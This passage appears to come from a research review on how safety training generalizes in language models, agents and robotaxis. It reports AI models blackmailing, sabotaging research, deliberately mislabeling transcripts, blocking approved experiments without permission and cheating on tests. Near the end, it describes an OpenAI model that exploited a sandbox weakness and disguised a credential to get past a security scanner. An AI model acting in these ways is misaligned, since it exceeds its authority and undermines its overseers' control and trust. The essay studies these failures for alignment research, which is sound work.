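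After training on examples that closely resembled the test and all showed the right action, the average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. A lack of similar situations in training therefore could not explain the remaining 15%.

Next, the researchers changed the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting transcripts again avoided the unethical option but more often explained why. Training on the best set reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

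A third dataset was less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. One user, responsible for protecting a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The AI declines to choose a number, suggests ways to speed up the approval process, and says the people who run the grid should decide.

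| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action and ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data performed as well as the largest test-like dataset while using one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It contained only conversations, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would expect to transfer poorly to agents. Chat training can evidently transfer to agents, although the earlier chat data did not transfer well enough.

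The drop in misbehavior depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and conduct it wants from Claude, and rewrote the response to fit better. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misbehavior only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

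Success on the honeypots did not guarantee better behavior elsewhere. In Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior in other situations, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

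### Situations or reasons

These results count against coverage as the main explanation, if that means having seen similar situations. The test-like data covered the relevant situations far better than the advice did, but worked less well per token. When the situations were roughly the same, better responses reduced misbehavior from 15% to 3% in one dataset and from 19% to 1% in the other.

The results fit better if coverage means the reasons included in the training data. To create the advice data, the researchers had Claude derive principles from the constitution, then write several types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type. The set therefore covered many principles, each in a few settings. A model that has learned why someone should not bypass oversight can apply that reasoning to a power grid or to its own shutdown. In Mustakim and Lehnert's corridor task, an agent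 similarly needed training in every abstract state but not at every distance from the goal.

Training on reasons may also work partly by changing which states a language model reaches before it acts. If the model first writes out its options and what is wrong with each, it then chooses its action from a state that contains those objections. Claude did this in the blackmail test after training on advice. It considered using the affair, called that manipulative and decided to comply with the shutdown.

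The advice was also closer to the test than its format suggests. To generate it, the researchers started with a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests. The users in the dataset could often reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI faces the same conflict in the honeypots.

Broader coverage of situations still helped. In another experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) to reinforcement learning environments in which users make harmful requests. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. Performance on the honeypots improved somewhat faster during training when these environments were mixed in. As with the background colors in the cross-shaped grid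 of Weltevrede and colleagues, varying something irrelevant may have taught the model not to depend on it. But the tools and system prompts changed together, so the result does not show how much the unused tools contributed.

### Changing the prior on a larger scale

Since stories had helped, the researchers also tried to teach the constitution through documents. They generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss it, and mixed them with stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents were unrelated to the test. The rate kept falling as the set grew to about 350 million tokens.

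Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Models that recalled it more accurately also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they did more than memorize the text. Models that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness.

This approach changes the model's default behavior instead of covering more situations. A better pretraining prior can help a language model behave safely in situations that its safety training missed. Documents alone were not enough in these experiments, since 19% remained.

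The study has other limits. It mainly used two sizes of Claude model, and Anthropic's training methods and constitution may have affected the results in ways that other developers could not reproduce. The researchers do not fully understand why documents work better than chat data. They also do not expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. The models in the experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but later models might have.

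### New situations after the fix

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for failures in new simulated deployments and found several, including in recent Claude models.

In one experiment, models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate was 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Some models wrote that they chose the label to protect behavior they considered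 right.

In another scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Opus 4.8 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 5 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. In both scenarios, models acted for ethical reasons but exceeded their authority. Training on reasons did not necessarily cause these failures, which also occurred in other companies' models. But to behave safely, a model that is concerned about ethics must also learn when that concern permits it to act and when it should only object or decline.

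The researchers searched deliberately for failures, often adjusting a scenario to particular models, so these rates do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They also consider 20 runs too few to rank models. The results show only that a perfect score on the old test left other failures undetected. Anthropic acknowledged a similar gap in September 2026, after several of its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that contained signs of both simulation and reality. It reported that it had never tested such an exercise before the attacks. In the same investigation, adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced one of the faults involved, biased reasoning, on an evaluation that was not part of training.

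### Broader coverage with other factors fixed

In the Claude experiments, several properties of the data often changed at once. In *Internalized Experience* (November 2026), Long, Dai and colleagues isolated the breadth of coverage. They trained small language models on records of tasks with exact rules, such as stacking blocks, where a gripper can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The models then had to identify valid actions or predict the results of actions in new instances, without access to the training records.

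Breadth here means the number of different state-action pairs in the records at each step. The researchers increased it by drawing records from 1,600 source examples instead of 50. The rules, action types, sequence length and number of training steps stayed the same, so the model saw each source example far less often.

As the training examples became more varied, the share of valid actions that the model identified correctly in artificial worlds rose from 39.0% to 61.8%, with most of the gain by 800 sources. An answer counted only if the model gave it for every tested order of the options. The share of next states it predicted correctly rose from 20.8% to 46.3%. In established planning tasks, accuracy improved in 12 of 13 domains, including by 18 percentage points for stacking blocks, but accuracy in one domain stayed near zero however varied the examples were. The amount of training was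 the same throughout, so the gains came from the greater variety of examples.

Varying the sequence length mattered even more. Models trained only on sequences of 16 actions predicted the final state correctly in 64.4% of tests, averaged over several lengths. Models trained on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions reached 99.0%, with 30% fewer tokens. Both did almost equally well on sequences of 16 actions, but the models trained on the mixture scored about 60 percentage points higher on sequences of one or four. Training only on long sequences did not teach models to handle short ones well, even though the same rules applied.

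Adding more types of action instead lowered accuracy. When the number of types rose from 5 to 20, accuracy on the same 200 questions about the five shared types fell from 98.7% to 47.7%. The model had more rules to learn in the same amount of training, so it got less practice on each one. With a fixed training budget, adding examples of a known rule can therefore help the model learn, while adding new rules can hurt.

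The main experiments used a model with only half a billion parameters and tested it on the same kinds of tasks it was trained on. The tests measured whether the model had learned what an action does, which it would need to know to avoid harm, but they included no harmful options for it to reject.

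## Narrow training that changes language models broadly

Fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) can change its answers to questions unrelated to that dataset, for better or worse. Policy gradient, by contrast, leaves a linear controller unchanged in every direction that training did not reach. The language model results are the strongest evidence against the idea that a model behaves safely only in the kinds of situations its safety training covered.

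### Insecure code and bad advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that these malicious answers included praise for dictators and made up 20% of answers to eight selected questions but 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

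When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not cause it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The two flawed-code datasets contained nearly identical code, so a coverage measure that counts topics or programs would not distinguish them. They differed in what the answers implied about the intentions behind them.

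Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any area caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

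The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

More realistic training had weaker effects. When the researchers rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned beforehand or became slightly incoherent afterward.

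The damage can also be easy to reverse. In the same study, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. Quick recovery in one test is therefore weak evidence that a repair will last.

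### Overlap between unrelated questions

A short calculation shows why the proof for linear controllers does not carry over. That proof relied on the inner product of two states, which is zero if they are perpendicular. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the overlap between two gradients. Let g_train be the gradient that makes a training answer more likely, and g_test the gradient that makes some answer to a different question more likely. A small training step of size η changes the log-probability of the second answer by about

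η × (g_test · g_train)

The model uses the same parameters for both questions, so this product is rarely zero.

Nadaf measured such an overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using test questions unrelated to the training data. The first update on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers, with a cosine of about 0.019 between the update and the gradient favoring those answers. The cosine for a random direction was 0.000003, but the first update on harmless chat had a higher cosine than insecure code, at 0.023. Overlap explains how training can affect questions it never included, but not why insecure code in particular would make a model malicious.

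Nadaf also compared the first update on insecure code with the first update on the same code framed as educational. The insecure version pushed harder toward misaligned answers in 69% of the groups of test questions, and the difference was about 7% of the effect the two updates shared. That difference did not show up in the answers the models wrote after training. Of those answers, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The original control experiment therefore did not replicate in this model's behavior.

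### Good conduct learned from health conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behavior can spread in the same way. They generated conversations with criteria for a good response to each. The conversations covered 12 domains and tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

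The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that other teams or earlier projects had built for other purposes. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, the replacement data contained only health conversations. This model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. The table gives four of the results, with higher scores meaning better behavior:

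| Evaluation | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behavior | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

In the coding tasks, a model can pass the tests only by cheating. Health conversations have no such tests, yet the score nearly tripled to 0.400, which is still low. The last gain in the table was not statistically significant.

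As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial behavior improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what the training rewarded, not only on the situations it covered.

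Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the models only on cases where neither refused, and found an average gain of 0.110 over 20 evaluations. Seven of these measured the trained traits directly. Without those seven, the average gain was about 0.06, and the gains for scheming and for deception in written reasoning were close to zero.

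The gains were also smaller on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used conversations from real use, where the average improvement was 3.6 points. On another set of impossible coding tasks, which the researchers used to study whether a monitor could detect cheating, the rate of misbehavior barely changed (49.7% with standard training and 47.3% with beneficial traits).

### Personas from pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training on advice about cars would affect a model's views on robbing banks. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, so each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

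A made-up calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than careful start at 1 to 1,000. A malicious assistant leaves a security hole in half its answers, and a careful one leaves one by accident in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after three flawed answers and 1,000 to 1 after six. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant provide it equally often, and the odds do not change. Gradient descent does not literally perform this calculation, but the calculation matches the pattern seen in the educational control. Marks and colleagues explain *inoculation prompting* in the same way. Adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment, even though the training answers stay the same.

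Wang and colleagues found evidence for this mechanism inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested them by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it. The feature they call the toxic persona had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

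Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from such stories, but they did not test whether a model trained without the stories would lack the features.

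Training on bad advice also weakens some of a model's features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating these features can re-align a misaligned model. However, suppressing many of them in the original model did little to misalign it, so the change involves more than a single switch between a good and an evil character.

Nadaf presented the same response to a model after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and used the difference in internal activity to extract a small set of directions. These directions were similar in four unrelated domains. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But blocking the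 directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it had nothing to generalize. Nadaf also extracted the directions after the model's instruction training, so the experiment does not show that they came from pretraining.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. Before any narrow fine-tuning, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions. These recordings predicted how well aligned the model's answers to each question would be after that fine-tuning, even when the recordings came from the version that had only been pretrained.

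Explaining that result does not require personas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes persona explanations as anthropomorphic and proposes to explain the spread by how similarly the base model represents the training data and the test questions. The two explanations often make the same predictions, because a shared persona is one way for two texts to be similar. An experiment could distinguish them by using training data that the base model represents much like the test questions but that implies nothing about the speaker's character.

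If personas controlled most behavior, models that do well on one alignment test should also do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this on 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models and found an average correlation of 0.107 between two evaluations. This is more than chance would produce, since shuffled scores gave values between −0.019 and 0.029. But if two tests had a correlation of 0.107, one ranking would account for about 1% of the variation in the other. Even two tests of cheating for reward did not correlate strongly with each other. Adjusting for general capability lowered the average to 0.063. A shared trait may exist, but most of what these tests measure is specific to each test.

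### From written dilemmas to actions

*Teaching Claude Why* found that training on advice to users reduced misbehavior by Claude agents. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, found similar transfer without help from a stronger model. The researchers gave Qwen 3.6-27B a document describing how it should behave. The model used it to write pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act. The model also wrote the grading criteria and judged its own answers. The training data contained about 14,000 prompts, each calling for a single reply.

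The researchers then tested the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps. In the email scenarios used for the blackmail tests, the average rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, with no loss on harmless tasks.

Much simpler training achieved most of the first improvement, reducing the rate in the email scenarios to 11.6%. The same model wrote ordinary prompts about the same domains and threats, then learned from answers it had given when shown the document. As in the OpenAI study, training on the same situations had different effects elsewhere depending on the feedback. With the full set of prompts, rewarding only agreement with the document raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, above its starting value. Rewarding only the criteria written for each task lowered it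 to 16.1 but did not help in the email scenarios.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows both violations and compliance spreading in the same kind of environment. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained with reinforcement learning to complete workflows with stated limits, such as a maximum number of requests to an outside service. It could always finish the work within the limits, but breaking them earned more reward. In the safety-trained version, any violation during a run reduced the reward by 1 point. If the best permitted run earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 1.0 before the penalty, any penalty above 0.3 makes the permitted run the better choice.

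On tasks with limited requests, the original model finished the work without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone reduced this to 25.0%, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. Mixing in tasks that did not reward violations delayed the problem but did not prevent it. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, 18.8% of attempts involved a profitable violation, compared with 81.3% when all the tasks did. Further training on this mixture raised the figure to 97.9%.

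Shen then tested these models on release workflows that neither had trained on, in which the owner changes the rules partway through so that an earlier approval or report no longer counts. The model trained on task reward completed 53.1% of the workflows safely, and the model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% safely. Both did all the work. The gap may overstate how much safety transferred, because the model trained on task reward had learned to break rules, and some of the difference could be damage that the penalty prevented. The benefit also varied across workflows, and was only 10.9 percentage points when the workflow added changing permissions for an outside vendor.

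Violations also spread beyond the training task. A model trained only on a software validation task triggered cheating flags in 68% of 25 game-like tasks, compared with 32% for the original model. Shen chose these tasks as illustrations, so the figures do not estimate a general rate. All the constructed workflows stated their rules explicitly, so the safety results measure whether models obey stated limits, not whether they recognize unstated ones.

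### Where the effects fade or reverse

Changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data has had mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned behavior. Adding stories about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1% of the data, raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. Adding positive stories worked much better than removing negative ones.

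OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same kind of stories in a more realistic training process. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. One model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another trained on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third trained on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

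On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On five of seven chat evaluations, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. On one of the other two, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. On agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI's documents amounted to about 340 million tokens, while *Alignment Pretraining* added about 5.5 billion. The amount cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced blackmail using about as many tokens as OpenAI did, in documents about Claude's constitution. Those documents discussed principles, while OpenAI's described fictional choices, and the later training also differed. Whichever difference mattered, training on text about good behavior does not automatically make a model behave well in very different situations.

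Monitors, which read a model's conversations and flag unsafe ones, also generalize unevenly. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure it left out. With false alarms limited to 1% of familiar safe conversations, a monitor based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but on average only 38.8% of unfamiliar ones. It caught none of the insecure code, which came from Betley and colleagues' dataset.

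To see whether more varied data would help, the researchers compared two ways of using the other six kinds of failure. They trained six monitors, each with one extra kind, and counted every conversation that at least one of them caught. They also trained a single monitor on all six kinds together. If the single monitor catches more conversations than the six catch between them, it has learned something from the combined data that it could not have learned from any one kind of failure. The single monitor was much better at detecting scheming and hidden tool use, but for most kinds of failure the two results were similar. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone.

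They also tried a cautious default, flagging any conversation that looked unlike the training data. One such detector raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%, but it flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples cut this to 7.6% without lowering the detection rate.

The training environment can even reverse whether larger models are safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful or flattering replies, and measured how much more each model exploited that half than the other. Larger models exploited users less when acting as a therapist, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They exploited users more when acting as a general assistant giving similar advice (+0.81) and on political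 questions (+0.72).

The prompts were part of the reason. The therapist role encouraged caution, and its prompt explicitly described some users as vulnerable. In the general advice setting, models had to infer which users wanted approval from their writing style, and larger models were better at this. When the researchers gave the general assistant the therapist's role and user descriptions, and removed the clues in writing style, the correlation became close to that in the therapist setting.

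Size alone did not protect the larger models in the therapist setting. Two base models with seven billion parameters exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to safety training, which makes harmful replies rare, so reinforcement learning rarely rewards them. They compared base and chat models only in this setting, and the two differ in more than safety training. Even if safety training protects a model in one environment, it may fail in another where the cues differ.

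### Did pretraining supply the coverage?

One way to reconcile these findings with the rest of the evidence is to count pretraining as coverage. Pretraining data describe honest and dishonest people in an enormous range of situations. Later training might then only select among behaviors that the model can already produce, as this simple mixture does:

P(answer | question) = the sum over characters c of w_c × P(answer | question, c)

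The model learns each character's answers in pretraining, and later training changes the weight w_c on each character. Suppose a careful character gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a malicious one 60% of the time. If the malicious character's weight rises from 0.1% to one third, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from about 0.16% to about 20%. Changing one weight affects the answers to every question, including questions that later training didn't cover.

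The mixture explains why a single reward signal or a small share of health conversations can have broad effects. It also fits the finding that internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which answers will go wrong. Reinforcement learning could still fail to select a behavior the model almost never produces, as the coverage principle describes.

Some models learned violations that they had not shown before training, but this does not refute the account. In one of Shen's comparisons, the original model committed no violations in 36 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, which is high enough for violations to be sampled and rewarded during reinforcement learning.

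The monitors' behavior is harder to explain. Their underlying models had almost certainly seen discussions of insecure code in pretraining, yet safety training did not lead them to flag it. Pretraining coverage is therefore not enough, and later training must also connect the relevant knowledge to the task. The midtraining results also suggest this, since the added stories had little effect after further training.

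The account also risks being unfalsifiable. It can explain the spread of good behavior by saying that pretraining contained it, and a failure to spread by saying that later training did not select it. Nobody can list everything in a pretraining corpus, so a test has to control what goes in. Researchers could pretrain two equally capable models, one of them without any text about malicious or deceptive characters, and fine-tune both on insecure code. If both became equally misaligned, selection among pretrained characters could not explain the misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to this experiment, but it removed only text about AI and kept text about human villains.

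To test whether good behavior generalizes from narrow training, researchers could invent a code of conduct that is absent from the pretraining data and does not follow from familiar moral rules, then teach it to a model using only health conversations. If the model also applied the code correctly to programming and finance, it would have learned a general rule from the later training rather than from pretraining.

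## Deployed cars and software agents

Robotaxis and software agents encounter situations that no experimenter chose. When they fail, regulators, school districts and the companies themselves sometimes publish what happened. Ideally, these reports would show whether training had left out the situation, whether the developer then added data about it, and whether the failure stopped. Companies rarely publish all of this, but some reports have enough detail to judge whether missing coverage is a plausible cause.

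### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this rule in Austin. After a similar incident in Atlanta, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

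Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes classified a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

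In these cases the car had already detected the bus and slowed or stopped, so a simple lack of school buses in training does not explain the failure. Two of the system's aims conflicted, and the wrong one took priority. Missing coverage could still have contributed if the new prediction method was trained on too few buses with their stop arms out, but Waymo has not published its training data.

Waymo installed new software on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. The filing also mentions other improvements around school buses, but it does not describe them or mention new training data.

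### Violations after the fix

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent for NHTSA on November 24, Topka (2025) asked Waymo about 19 school bus violations documented by the Austin school district. Five incidents that month came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Some of those cars may still have had the old version, since the update did not reach every car until November 17, but that cannot explain another violation on December 1. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

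In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if accurate, such an average is weak evidence of how the cars behave in one rare situation.

Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on buses' light patterns in various conditions, the closest thing in this case to deliberately adding coverage. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it was reviewing what it had learned and reported "material improvement" since its software changes, but it did not link any improvement to the new data.

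A violation on January 12 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Stopping and requesting help is a cautious default, but, like the robots' handover to a recovery controller, it only works if whoever takes over chooses correctly. The query also suggests that the software was uncertain about the signals, and more data on light patterns might help with that. The board had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

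In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

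The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the installation, while the period since then has lasted almost a year. If, for example, 20 incidents occurred in those eight weeks and 30 in the following 30 school weeks, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from 2.5 a week to one. A proper comparison would also account for how often the cars encountered school buses.

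Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This would be consistent with a later improvement in the cars' behavior, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first known incident.

### Simulating rare scenes

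Waymo also simulates situations that its cars rarely or never encounter. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar data (laser measurements of distance).

Engineers can control the simulated car's actions, rearrange the road and other road users, or use words to describe a change, such as different weather. They can also replay a real drive along another route, or convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street.

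The underlying model was trained on videos from outside Waymo's fleet, so it can generate scenes that none of the company's cars has recorded. The robot arms trained entirely in simulation showed that this kind of coverage can transfer to the real world. But Waymo's announcement does not compare failure rates with and without the generated scenes. It also describes the simulations as a safety benchmark, and the cars do not learn from scenes used only for testing.

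Simulated states also need the right feedback. If the simulator penalized a car more for blocking a school bus than for passing one, training with extra simulated buses would teach the car to pass them.

In April 2026, about two months after the announcement, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The incident shows that a car can detect a dangerous state and still take the wrong action. It is not a fair test of the simulator, because the published flood scene showed a cul-de-sac and Waymo has not said whether its cars trained on that scene.

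Waymo's first response was to keep its cars out of such states. While it developed a permanent remedy, it used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep them off fast roads where and when flooding was likely. It also changed the cars' scope of operation after finding that they might enter closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). Restricting where a system operates reduces the need for coverage without retraining, but only if the operator can tell in advance where the danger will be.

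### A model built for long tasks

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

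In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and told the user why.

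OpenAI paused access, investigated the causes, and found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. Training the model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. The company also built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around its safeguards.

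This case provides the best evidence in this section that training on neglected states repaired a failure. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of the memory training, and the weeks without serious incidents came after it had made all the changes. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, the model still attempted misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

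Long runs were also not entirely new to the model, since OpenAI had built it for them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the training itself caused the problem, because training the model not to give up also taught it to push against its limits.

### The attack on Hugging Face

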